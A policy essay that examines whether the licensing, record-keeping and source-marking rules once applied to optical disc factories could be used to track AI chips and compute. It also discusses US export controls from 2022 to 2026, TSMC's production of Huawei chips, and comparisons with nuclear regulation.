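# Tracking and licensing AI chips and compute on the model of optical disc regulation

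## How discs and AI chips are made, sold and used

An optical disc, such as a CD or DVD, is a plastic disc that stores music, film or software as a spiral of microscopic pits, which a player reads with a laser. In the 1990s, cheap factory-made copies of these discs spread through Asia, eastern Europe and Latin America, and several governments responded by regulating the factories as well as the sellers. An AI chip is a data-centre processor built to train and run AI models, such as Nvidia's H100, H200 and Blackwell. Since 2022 the United States has restricted where these chips may go, and some researchers have proposed keeping a register of every chip. Whether the tools that governments used on disc factories could work for AI chips depends a good deal on how factories make the two products and who handles them before they reach users.

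### From master recording to market stall

A pressed disc starts with a sheet of polished glass. The plant coats the glass with a light-sensitive layer, a laser beam recorder writes the data into that layer, and a developing bath washes away the exposed spots, leaving pits. Workers then add a thin film of metal and lower the glass into a nickel bath, where a nickel plate grows on it. The plate comes away as a negative, with bumps where the glass had pits. A plant can press discs from this first plate, but if the plate is damaged, the process has to start again from the glass. So the plant usually grows a positive copy from the first plate, and from that copy as many further negatives, called stampers, as the run needs.

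Each stamper goes into a mould, and a machine forces molten polycarbonate against it. Water cools the plastic, and a clear disc comes out with the data in it. The cycle takes 3 to 10 seconds, according to Crimson Ceremony's *Optical disc manufacturing*, a guide for record collectors. The disc then gets a layer of aluminium, a coat of lacquer and a printed label. Once the stamper exists, each further disc costs a few US cents.

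Mastering and pressing can happen in different plants, and even in different countries. The collectors' guide describes a South African pressing of a Nirvana album made from metal plates sent by Sonopress, a German plant. Pirates could use the same arrangement. *Piracy Report 2000* (2000), from IFPI, the record companies' international trade body, recorded a US$1 million settlement with a Swiss mastering plant that had made unauthorized masters of IFPI members' recordings for Bulgarian and Ukrainian clients.

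The International Intellectual Property Alliance (IIPA), a coalition of US copyright industries, estimated production capacity by counting moulding lines. IIPA's *Estimated Optical Disc Production Capacity in 80 Countries/Territories* (2007) uses a figure of 3.5 million discs a year per line for most countries. This is a modest assumption, since a line that made a disc every four seconds would reach it while standing idle more than half the time. IFPI put legitimate demand in Ukraine in 1999 at 5 million discs of all kinds, which two lines could have met, but Ukraine had capacity for about 70 million. In Paraguay, where IFPI knew of no legitimate plant, raids uncovered two covert plants, both backed by Hong Kong syndicates, that could together press some 50 million CDs a year. Paraguay had only about five million people, so the discs were plainly for export, and the country was already a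 transit point for pirate goods bound for the rest of Latin America.

The same surplus existed worldwide. IIPA put 2005 capacity at 29.6 billion discs, while IFPI's *The Recording Industry 2006 Piracy Report* (2006) put it at 60 billion, against a legitimate demand of 20 billion. Both totals are probably rough, because one is twice the other and both bodies were lobbying for factory controls. Even the lower total exceeds demand by about half. Smith (2005), speaking for IIPA, told a US Senate committee that pirates were using the excess to flood the world market. IIPA also cautioned that many plants in Hong Kong, Taiwan, the United States and Europe were filling legal orders, so a large industry was not proof of piracy.

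Discs were much harder to trace once they left the factory. Authorities in Frankfurt seized half a million CDs on their way from Ukraine to Uruguay. A 2006 survey of 2,000 British adults, reported by IFPI, found that about 55% of illegally bought CDs came from sources such as markets, street sellers and car boot sales, and the rest from friends, colleagues and the like. (By then most pirate discs were burned copies from small labs, which factory rules barely affected.) The difficulty of tracing discs is the practical case for starting regulation at the plant. In 2003 the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), whose members included several of the main producing economies, took up a paper submitted by the US. That paper, *Effective Practices for Regulations Related to Optical Disc Production*, called supervision of production "simpler and more efficient than civil or criminal measures"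 against copyright violations.

The paper describes three tools. Production licensing makes it an offence to press discs without the government's permission. A declaration duty requires plants to record what they make, order and ship, and in some countries to report those figures to an authority. The Source Identification Code (SID code) on each disc identifies the equipment that made its master or the mould that pressed it.

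### From chip design to rented server

More parties handle an AI chip than a disc, but far fewer firms are involved at the start. Most of the leading designers own no chip factory. The largest, Nvidia, reported revenue of $215.9 billion for the financial year to January 2026, with data-centre products accounting for $62.3 billion of the last quarter's $68.1 billion (Nvidia, 2026). AMD sells competing chips, and Google and Amazon design their own.

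The designer sends its finished layout to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies by printing circuits onto thin discs of silicon called wafers. This is the most concentrated stage of the chain. Taiwan's TSMC held a record 72.5% of the world foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung came next with 5.9%, followed by China's SMIC with 5.4%, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). These shares cover every kind of chip that foundries make, including cheap power-management chips for televisions, so they probably understate TSMC's position in AI processors. TSMC makes the main AI processors for Nvidia, AMD and Google.

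Few companies can afford to make advanced chips. TSMC spent $40.64 billion on plant and equipment in the first nine months of 2026, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. Its most advanced lines also depend on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML makes. A syndicate could hide a disc-pressing plant in Paraguay, but it is hard to see how anyone could hide an advanced chip plant.

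The processor needs very fast memory beside it, called high-bandwidth memory, which consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. A packaging firm then mounts the processor and the memory stacks on a common base, seals the assembly and tests it. This is the first point at which there is a finished AI chip to count. TSMC does much of the packaging itself, while ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States are the largest independent packagers.

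Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron then build the chips into servers. These can be sold in very large units, such as a liquid-cooled Nvidia system that combines 72 Blackwell processors with 36 general-purpose ones. Nvidia's direct customers include distributors and server builders as well as end users. Two direct customers accounted for 22% and 14% of its revenue in fiscal 2026, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026), which cites the annual report.

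A large direct customer may be only a middleman. In *Segment Information*, Nvidia estimates that 76% of its data-centre revenue from Taiwan-headquartered customers traced to end customers in the United States and Europe. Nvidia knows whom it invoiced but has to estimate where the machines went.

Most AI chips go to data centres, the largest of which belong to companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta. Some owners use the chips only for their own products. Others rent them out by the hour, which is the entire business of some smaller firms. The end user may therefore be a customer who never owns or sees the chips and lives in a different country from the data centre.

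### What compute is

Compute means computing power, and the word covers two quantities. Capacity is the number of operations a chip can perform each second. Work done is the number of operations a chip or group of chips has performed over some period.

US export rules measure capacity by total processing performance, or TPP. This is roughly the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. A rule that took effect in November 2026 sets a threshold of 12 million TPP, which equals roughly 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure of about 750 H100 or H200 chips.

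The most work a chip can do is its peak rate multiplied by time. At its peak rate, one H100 would perform about 8.5 × 10¹⁹ operations in a day, and 750 of them would perform about 6.4 × 10²². In a hundred days, those 750 chips would perform about 6.4 × 10²⁴ operations, as would 7,500 chips in ten days. Real training runs fall well short of the peak rate, so these figures are ceilings. A count of somebody's chips therefore puts an upper limit on the work they can do in a given time, but it doesn't show how much they did or what it was for.

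Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that compute is the easiest input to AI for a government to control. Data and algorithms can easily be copied and shared, whereas chips are physical objects that a seller can withhold. Large projects can be detected because they need thousands of chips in big buildings that use a lot of power. The quantity of compute can be measured, and a few firms dominate the supply of chips. The paper includes an international chip registry among its example policies, though its authors disagree about which of those policies would be desirable. They also concede that some specialised models could be dangerous while needing little compute, and recommend excluding small-scale computing from any controls.

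Their case is strongest for capacity. A disc's content is fixed at the factory, so an inspector can play it to find out what it copies. A chip can be given different tasks after it leaves the factory, such as running a weather model in the morning and training a chatbot overnight, and the customer receives the results over a network while the chip stays where it is.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, advised for years that selling computing capacity fell outside those controls. Its reasoning, quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), was that the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the best chips could apparently rent time on them in neighbouring countries. The National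 Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top ten importers of AI chips as data centres were built there to serve that demand.

### US export controls, 2022 to 2026

These export controls are the closest existing system to chip tracking. An exporter must obtain a licence before sending a listed chip to a listed country or customer, and to get one it has to know who is buying. The rules have changed direction more than once.

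- October 2022: BIS restricted exports to China of high-end AI chips and chipmaking equipment, a step that CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022), from a Washington think tank, judged a landmark in relations between the two countries.
- October 2023: BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the chip rules, which now also reached chips sent to third countries for companies headquartered in China or Macau.
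- December 2024: BIS added high-bandwidth memory to the country-wide controls, one of eight changes that CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* (2024) sets out.
- January 2025: the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing scheme that would have sorted the whole world into tiers.
- January 2025, the same week: BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gave foundries and packaging firms new duties to check whose chips they were making.
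- April 2025: the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip designed to fit under the earlier limits, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge.
- May 2025: BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- December 2025: President Trump said that Nvidia could sell AI chips to China, the last entry in Free Malaysia Today's *The US-China chip war in dates* (2025).
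- January 2026: BIS eased its review of licences for H200-class chips bound for China, as Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) explains, on conditions that, in the text of the Federal Register (2026), include a cap of half the volume shipped for use in the United States.
- May 2026: BIS (2026) reminded exporters that companies headquartered in China still needed licences wherever in the world the chips were going.
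- November 2026: a new rule required a licence where a data centre anywhere gives companies headquartered in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo, access to more than 12 million TPP, added licences for five countries including Malaysia and Singapore, and formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule.

BIS now maintains that the October 2023 wording already forbade renting such chips to Chinese companies through third countries. The law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's assertions about past deployments contestable.

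The system tracks chips only loosely, because most of the information is in private firms' files. Under the November rule, for instance, BIS expects an exporter to keep records of the checks that a foreign data centre runs on its own customers, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Tracking is also limited because the rules apply to exports and transfers, so an ordinary sale from a US distributor to a US company generally needs no licence and leaves no record with BIS.

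## What the comparison claims, premise by premise

Disc regulators were looking for CDs that factories had pressed without permission to copy the recordings on them. An AI chip is usually lawful when it leaves the factory. It becomes a problem when it reaches a buyer whom a government has barred, or when someone uses it for work that a government wants to prevent. Anyone who wants to copy disc law for chips must therefore decide what corresponds to a disc.

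### Three candidates for the disc

In this comparison, the disc could correspond to the chip, the AI model that chips produce, or the computing power that a data centre sells. Three cases show how far each reading applies. In the smuggling case, someone carries a chip across a border without the necessary licence. In the rental case, a foreign firm buys time on a chip that stays where it is. In the copying case, someone copies a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which are stored as a computer file. Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that running a single copy of a model might take only a few dozen chips.

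The comparison treats the chip as the disc and the foundry as the pressing plant, so the relevant tools are a production licence, a record of output and a mark on each item. These tools suit the smuggling case fairly well. US agencies are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm that supplies computing power to Chinese companies, diverted Nvidia chips to China. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. Singapore and Malaysia have been investigating whether servers or chips that passed through Malaysia went on to other destinations, contrary to declarations. Investigators in such cases need to know which chips a company received and where each one is now, and marks and transfer records would help with both.

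A smuggled chip differs from a pirate disc in its origin. The plant that pressed a pirate disc had usually joined in the offence, or at least had not asked whose recording it was copying. TSMC may make a smuggled chip on the same line, and for the same customer, as a chip that goes lawfully to a data centre in Virginia, so licensing the foundry does little to prevent that smuggling. Licensing does more where the foundry's customer is a front for somebody else. The APEC paper's conditions for a pressing licence include a similar safeguard, a duty to verify that customers have the rights holder's authorization. The November 2026 rule likewise requires a licence to export certain advanced chips made for a designer without approved or authorised status, whatever the destination, as The National Law Review explains.

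Treating the chip as the equivalent of the disc does not address rental, because a foreign firm can use a chip that stays at its recorded location with its mark intact. It also does not address copying, because a file can be taken without moving the chip.

Alternatively, the chip could correspond to the pressing machine and the AI model to the disc, which makes the rules on equipment the relevant part of disc law. APEC recommended licences for importing and exporting pressing machines, masters, stampers and raw materials, and records of every transfer of machinery. To comply with World Trade Organization rules, the trade licences were to be "automatic", meaning that officials would not refuse them. The licences were meant to track how much equipment moved and where. A chip registry would work in much the same way. US export controls differ, since BIS can and does refuse licences.

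On this view, a smuggled chip is like a disc-pressing machine moved without permission, which could be an offence under disc law even if the machine had not yet pressed anything. Renting out chips is like a plant's ordinary business of filling orders from clients abroad, whom the plant has to check. Copying is harder to fit into the comparison. A model is trained once and can then be copied with little effort, so its weights are closer to a stamper than to a disc. Disc law controlled stampers, but making one took a plating bath, whereas anyone with enough storage can copy weights. The nearest disc equivalent to copying weights is burning discs on a computer. APEC noted in 2003 that commercial burning outside the plants was fast becoming a major problem, and suggested that governments register the people who did it.

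Chips run models as well as train them, so in this comparison they correspond to disc players as well as to the presses that make discs. The optical disc regimes that APEC surveyed regulated factories but not players, which the industry licensed privately. *On-Device Watermarking* (Kherraz, 2025) explains that makers of Blu-ray players need a licence to get the decryption keys, and that the licensing body can revoke a hacked player's key so that new discs will not play on it. Kherraz uses this as a precedent for cameras and microphones that would sign their recordings to distinguish them from AI-generated material. Revocable keys are closer to proposals for controlling chips remotely than to anything in the factory rules.

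The last candidate treats the data centre as the plant and rented compute as its output. The relevant tools are licensed premises, order records, customer checks and surprise inspections. This version suits the rental case best, and it is roughly what the United States adopted in November 2026. The new rule's threshold of 12 million TPP is about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. An operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting chips between networked sites, because the rule counts linked data centres together. The rule can also apply to chips already in place if their owner later starts serving restricted customers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the licence requirement extends to remote access used to train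 or supply models for the restricted companies. Nvidia set a cruder limit that month, telling data-centre operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*.

A data-centre licence is less useful against smuggling, because a chip that disappears on the way never enters a licensed operator's books. A licence helps against copied weights only when someone runs them at scale, since serving a stolen model to millions of people requires a large data centre but running it privately for a small group does not. Even rented compute is harder to inspect than disc pressing was. Disc plants had to keep a sample of every title they pressed, which an inspector could play. An hour of compute leaves no such sample unless the operator records the customer's work, and most customers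 would object to that.

US rules now combine two of these answers. BIS treats the chip much like a disc at the foundry and the border, and treats the data centre much like a disc plant when it rents out compute. Copied model weights fall largely outside both. The AI Diffusion Rule, which was never enforced, would have controlled certain weights directly, but Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule removed that category.

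### The six premises

The argument for regulating AI chips like optical discs is that licences, declarations and marks would let governments track the chips and the use of their compute, which would prevent some harm. It rests on six premises, each of which could be false.

1. Production passes through a few makers whom the law can reach. This fails if someone can make the product in a hidden plant, or in a country that will not apply the rules.
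2. Their output can be counted. This fails if makers or owners can report false figures and nobody has an independent way to check them.
3. An item can be tied to its source. This fails if people can remove or forge the mark, or if the item is something like an hour of compute, which has no surface to mark.
4. An item can be found, and its misuse recognised. This fails if the item disappears after sale, or if an inspector who finds it cannot tell forbidden use from permitted use.
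5. Someone has the power and the motive to act. This fails if the authority lacks jurisdiction or staff, or if its government stands to gain more from the trade than from stopping it.
6. Those shut out cannot get the same thing elsewhere. This fails if another supplier, a weaker product in larger numbers, or a different method would do the job.

The meaning of "item" can easily shift between these premises. The claim about a few makers is strongest for chips, because TSMC makes so many of them, and counting and marking also make most sense for chips. But recognising misuse is a claim about computation, so there the item has to be compute. The argument therefore needs a link between chip production and forbidden training runs. The available link is that the number of chips a company owns limits how much computation it can do. A chip count can show that a company has too few chips to have trained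 a very large model, but not what a company with more chips has done.

Existing export controls depend on the later premises. According to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), these controls assume that someone can verify the end use and end user after the sale, detect diversion through third countries, and stop barred parties from renting equivalent compute or combining weaker chips. Ansari concludes that the controls themselves provide none of these abilities. The November rule has since addressed renting, though mainly by requiring suppliers and data centres to ask more questions.

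The premises can also be partly true. Covert plants in Paraguay did not make factory licensing useless elsewhere, and a scheme that caught half of all diverted chips might still be worth having. How much leakage is tolerable depends on how many chips it takes to do harm. Nuclear regulators have faced a similar question.

### Compute and uranium

AI is compared with nuclear technology far more often than with discs. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on the nuclear precedent. The nuclear comparison closest to chip tracking is in an appendix to the 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues. Miners extract uranium ore, processors turn it into a concentrate called yellowcake, and enrichment plants turn the yellowcake into low-enriched or highly enriched uranium. Similarly, fabrication turns materials into chips, and training uses the chips to produce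 a model below or above some level of capability. Both processes are long, expensive and potentially open to monitoring.

Sastry and colleagues are mainly interested in how nuclear material is accounted for. Governments and the International Atomic Energy Agency track who produces it, where it goes and how its holders use and dispose of it, using serial numbers, inspections and remote monitoring. They suggest that similar methods could track chips from the foundry to the data centre. They also point out that each of the dual-use goods overseen by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a body of exporting states, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas some steps in the chip supply chain have only one.

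The chip's place in this comparison is unsettled, as it is in the comparison with discs. In the main sequence, chips correspond to yellowcake, but according to a note, a chip is more like a centrifuge because it is where the processing happens, and the data centre is like the enrichment plant. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes that governments "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". These comparisons imply different policies, because enriched uranium must be guarded and accounted for, whereas with a centrifuge, inspectors also care about what it is producing.

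Other papers base institutional proposals on the nuclear model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) reuses the enrichment analogy to propose a Secure Chips Agreement, which Ansari describes as modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments license the production of high-performance chips and set national quotas, with audits comparing actual with reported output. This licence resembles a disc-plant licence in form, but the practices APEC recommended did not include a cap on volume.

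Uranium is a better comparison than optical discs for judging how much leakage matters. Nuclear inspectors pay close attention to breakout time, the minimum time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. A similar calculation is possible for compute. The roughly 750 H100s that make up the November rule's threshold would need about 156 days, even at their peak rate, to reach 10²⁵ operations, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities. Ten times as many chips could do it in 16 days. A few dozen stray chips therefore matter very little for training a large model, although they might be enough to run a stolen one. Disc regulators had no such threshold, because every pirate disc did a small amount of damage.

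Sastry and colleagues acknowledge limits to their analogy with nuclear controls. Chips are not radioactive, so border officials would find them harder to detect, and inspectors could not use the many nuclear methods that measure radiation. Uranium's enrichment level also narrows its possible uses, whereas a capable AI model has many. Nuclear controls took decades to develop, often in response to crises, and they failed to stop North Korea from acquiring nuclear weapons. Sastry and colleagues are still encouraged that there has been no nuclear terrorism, and they think the controls probably deserve some credit.

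Hatz reports the usual objections to using nuclear policy as a precedent for AI: AI is a general-purpose technology, software is hard to detect, private companies do most of the work, and people disagree about the risks. She replies that a precedent can be useful without being a close match, since we can learn from why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. Her defence applies equally well to optical discs, which are an even less obvious model for AI.

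The nuclear and optical disc precedents differ most on copying. According to Sastry and colleagues, nuclear proliferation has no obvious parallel to the release of a model's weights. Nuclear weapon designs are easy to copy but of little use without fissile material. Someone who has a model's weights can skip the expensive training step, because the compute has already been used. Disc regulators did face a similar problem, first with discs burned from a single copy and then with music files that needed no disc.

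## Licensing the makers

A production licence is a government's permission to make a product, usually at a named address and for a limited time. Anyone who makes the product without one commits an offence, whoever the buyer is. An export licence permits someone to send a product to a particular country or customer. A patent licence is a private contract in which the owner of an invention lets somebody else use it, usually for a royalty. A CD plant in Malaysia after 2000 could need a production licence from the government, a patent licence from Philips, which had developed the CD with Sony, and permission from the owner of every recording it copied.

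BIS treats its January 2025 rule for foundries and packaging firms as an export control, but the rule has much in common with a production licence. It applies when chips leave the factory and can delay chips that are not bound for China.

### What the disc laws required

Copyright law had made pirate discs illegal long before governments began licensing disc plants, but to prove piracy an investigator had to show that a disc copied a specific recording without its owner's consent. Under a licensing law, the investigator only had to show that the plant had no licence or had pressed discs away from its licensed address. APEC recommended that governments treat both as crimes and hold managers and owners personally responsible for their companies' offences.

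Under APEC's scheme, one central authority issued the licences, which plants needed to make masters and stampers as well as blank, recordable and recorded discs. A law on pressing alone would not have covered a plant like the Swiss one that made masters for clients abroad. Licences were to be renewable and of limited length, which let officials review each plant regularly. Hong Kong and Malaysia set the limit at three years.

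A licensee had to agree in advance to surprise inspections. APEC wanted inspectors to be able to arrive without notice and take samples and records. It also recommended letting them force entry, because owners of rogue plants used any delay to get rid of evidence or escape.

Malaysia's *Optical Discs Regulations 2000*, available from the World Intellectual Property Organization, show what a licensing office wanted to know. Applicants had to give the nationality and shareholding of each director, the model of each machine and the serial number of each mould. They also had to name their clients and polycarbonate suppliers, and state what share of their output went abroad and how much polycarbonate they bought each year. The annual fee was 2,000 ringgit for a company's main plant and 1,000 for each additional one, too little to deter applicants. The public could inspect the register of licensed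 manufacturers during working hours.

The Philippines' *Implementing Rules and Regulations of the Optical Media Act of 2003* (2005) went further by requiring a company to register with the Optical Media Board and then obtain a separate licence for each activity at each place of business, again for no more than three years. Without that licence, the company could not get its ordinary business permits, and customs would not release its machines or materials. Shops that let the public burn discs for a fee also needed a licence, although a burner in a home computer did not count as manufacturing equipment.

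The Philippine rules also required plants to check their customers. Before starting a job, a plant had to have the customer identify the copyrighted works and provide documents proving the right to copy them. If the customer had no documents or the order looked suspicious, the plant had to contact the copyright owner directly. A plant that knowingly pressed discs for a customer without the owner's consent could lose its equipment. But a plant that reported an order to the Board in writing, with full details, within five working days of receiving it was treated as having acted in good faith. This arrangement helped both sides, since a plant could protect itself when it was unsure of a customer, and the Board learned about the order while there was still time to act.

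In a side letter to their 2003 trade agreement, Singapore promised the United States that it would regulate disc plants. Legal Wires' *Manufacture of Optical Discs Act 2004*, a summary for lawyers, describes the law that followed. Under the Act, "manufacture" covers mastering, replicating or both. The Registrar of Optical Discs can change a licence's conditions, suspend it or cancel it, and the licensee can appeal to the minister. Officers can inspect licensed premises and access computers and data. The Act was still law in March 2026.

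Licensing probably did little to screen out dishonest applicants. The Philippine Board had 15 working days to decide on an application, and its grounds for refusal were mostly past convictions, previously cancelled licences and false statements. A pirate with a clean record and a properly completed application could get a licence. The licence was more useful afterwards, when an inspector could compare the machines in the factory with those listed on the application.

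### Control of machines and materials

Some governments also licensed the equipment. Hong Kong banned importing mastering and replication machines without a licence. According to APEC, China's controls in the late 1990s let the authorities shut factories that had imported equipment without permission, and stopped more equipment from coming in. Thailand drafted a requirement to report raw materials. The Philippine rules were the broadest. A company needed a licence even to possess pressing equipment or disc-making materials, and had to record the serial number and the other party's name for every purchase, lease, sale or disposal of a machine.

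The equivalent for chips is controlling the machines that foundries use. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added restrictions on certain chipmaking equipment, including some made outside the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, an item made abroad can fall under US export law if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or comes from a plant that is itself such a product. In December 2024 BIS used this rule to restrict equipment bound for 16 named companies that it linked to China's effort to make advanced chips. In January 2025 it extended the controls to any facility, named or not, where the supplier knows advanced chips are being made. It also added controls on parts, software and technology that would make older lithography machines more precise.

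BIS aims to keep machines out of particular factories. This takes fewer countries than tracking disc presses did, because only a few make the most advanced equipment, but all of them must take part. Dutch and Japanese companies supply much of that equipment, and their governments have not always acted as quickly as Washington. Members of the US Congress have proposed the MATCH Act, which would press allied governments to align their equipment controls with the American ones.

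Equipment controls do nothing about a foundry that already has the best machines and makes chips for outside customers. Such a foundry may not know whom it is making chips for.

### TSMC and the Huawei chips

In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart, found that TSMC had made a processor inside Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI chip. BIS had put Huawei on its Entity List, which names companies that exporters need a licence to supply, in 2019, and US rules had cut Huawei off from TSMC's advanced plants in 2020. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered a matching part. Sophgo denied having any business with Huawei, but BIS put it on the Entity List in January 2025. The think tank CSIS later reported, citing government officials, that TSMC had made more than two million of these processors and that all had gone to Huawei.

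At that volume, it is fair to ask how TSMC could have missed it. A foundry knows which manufacturing process it used, how large each piece of silicon is and who paid for it. It also has the customer's layout, which it needs to print the chip. But BIS acknowledged that contracts may forbid a foundry to analyse a customer's design, and that a chip's performance is hard to work out from a design file. If an outside firm does the packaging, the foundry may also not know what the finished product contains.

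In October 2023 BIS had given foundries a warning sign. If a product was to have more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the foundry had to treat it as likely to need a licence, whatever the customer claimed. By 2025 BIS had concluded that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could also exceed its performance limits. A customer could order a chip just under that threshold, or have a packaging firm combine several smaller pieces into a product above it, and in both cases the foundry was relying on the customer's word.

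### How the foundry rule works

The January 2025 rule applies to logic chips, which calculate rather than store data. It covers any made on a "16/14 nanometer node" or a more advanced generation of manufacturing process, and any with non-planar transistors, which stand up from the surface of the silicon. Many of these chips, such as phone processors, have nothing to do with AI.

When a foundry or packaging firm wants to export such a chip, or transfer it within a foreign country, BIS presumes that it is a data-centre AI chip in the strictest category of its controls. The company must follow all the rules for that category unless it can overcome the presumption. BIS originally allowed three ways to do so.

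1. The designer of the chip is "approved" or "authorised".
2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, and attests that the finished package is below a transistor limit.
3. A packaging firm on BIS's approved list does the packaging and gives the same attestation.

The transistor limit is 30 billion for the whole package. For a package without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. An Nvidia H100 has about 80 billion transistors.

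Nobody has to count actual transistors. The rule defines an approximate count for each die, or piece of silicon, as follows:

approximate transistor count = transistor density of the node × area of the die

Density here means the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. If a process fits 100 million, a die of 250 square millimetres counts as 25 billion transistors and passes, but two of these dies in one package count as 50 billion and fail. A customer cannot understate the count, because the foundry knows the process and can measure the die.

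BIS chose these tests because somebody other than the customer can check them. It described the node as "immediately verifiable by the foundry", and the transistor count as verifiable when the foundry and the packaging firm talk to each other. Total processing performance, the measure behind the export limits, is closer to what BIS cares about, but a foundry would have to trust the designer's figure. The cruder tests also cover large chips that are harmless, and the lists of approved and authorised designers exist partly to let those through.

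BIS's original list of 33 approved designers included Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon and Apple, as well as Boeing, Tesla and the payments company Block. A government committee assesses applicants on their record of complying with export controls, their ownership, and their ability to guard against diversion and misuse. Companies headquartered in China, or in any other country under a US arms embargo, cannot apply, because BIS reasoned that they might come under heavy pressure to give foundries false information.

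BIS trusts authorised designers for a limited time without vetting them, because of where they are based. They must be headquartered in Taiwan or in one of two groups of countries, mostly US allies, and have no parent company in an embargoed country. They must also give the foundry information about themselves, which it reports to BIS every quarter. The foundry fills in a questionnaire on each designer, covering, for example, whether the final destination is a freight forwarder and whether anyone seems to be overpaying. If a worrying answer remains unexplained, the foundry must investigate before going ahead.

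The approved list of packaging firms had 24 names, including Amkor, ASE and TSMC itself. A firm not on the list can still package chips, but its attestation does not overcome the presumption.

The rule would probably have caught the Sophgo orders. They used a 7-nanometre process, which falls within the presumption, and a Chinese company can be neither approved nor authorised. TSMC would therefore have needed a licence unless it or an approved packaging firm could vouch for a transistor count under 30 billion. The rule is less effective against a designer in Taipei or Toronto that is secretly buying for someone else. The foundry then has to find out who controls its customer, which it cannot do by measuring chips. To catch such cases, BIS relies on the questionnaire and on its own chance to read the reports.

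### Whether the rule was in force before November 2026

BIS stated in November 2026 that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". According to the official texts, this statement does not cover the foundry rule, which BIS had issued in the same week as the AI Diffusion Rule. The foundry rule took effect on 16 January 2025, and companies had to comply from 31 January. The first quarterly reports were due by 31 May 2025, after BIS had announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.

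In April 2026 BIS extended a deadline in the foundry rule, which it would have had no reason to do if it had abandoned the rule. Under the original text, a designer could count as authorised based on its location alone until 13 April 2026. After that it also had to have applied for approved status, and its authorised status would expire 180 days after the application. Six days before the deadline, *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved it to 31 December 2026, to give companies more time to apply and BIS more time to process the applications. BIS expected the extension to produce 20 more approved designers.

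The rule was arguably still weaker than it looked. BIS had written in January 2025 that the presumption worked together with a worldwide licence requirement, which came from the AI Diffusion Rule. Once BIS decided not to enforce the Diffusion Rule, a foundry could presumably send a chip that failed all three tests to a customer in, say, Singapore without a licence. The presumption, the lists and the reports remained, but for many countries they were no longer backed by a licence requirement.

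### The tightening of November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also introduced the control on foreign data centres, restored the licence requirement behind the presumption. Foundries and packaging firms now need a licence to send chips in the strictest category to any destination, unless the designer is approved or authorised.

The same rule removed two of the three ways for designers in certain places to overcome the presumption. According to The National Law Review, attestations by the foundry or by an approved packaging firm no longer overcome it if the designer or its ultimate parent is in a country that already faced chip restrictions or in one of the five that BIS added in November (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil). Such a designer generally has to be approved or authorised. A foundry therefore has to check the location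 of both the designer and its ultimate parent.

Suppose a Malaysian company designs a 7-nanometre chip for network equipment with 10 billion transistors. Until November, an approved packaging firm could certify the count and free the chip from the presumption. Now, despite the low count, the chip is in the same category as an H100 unless BIS approves the company. For designers in these countries, the rule now depends on who the customer is rather than on the physical test that BIS praised in 2025 for being verifiable.

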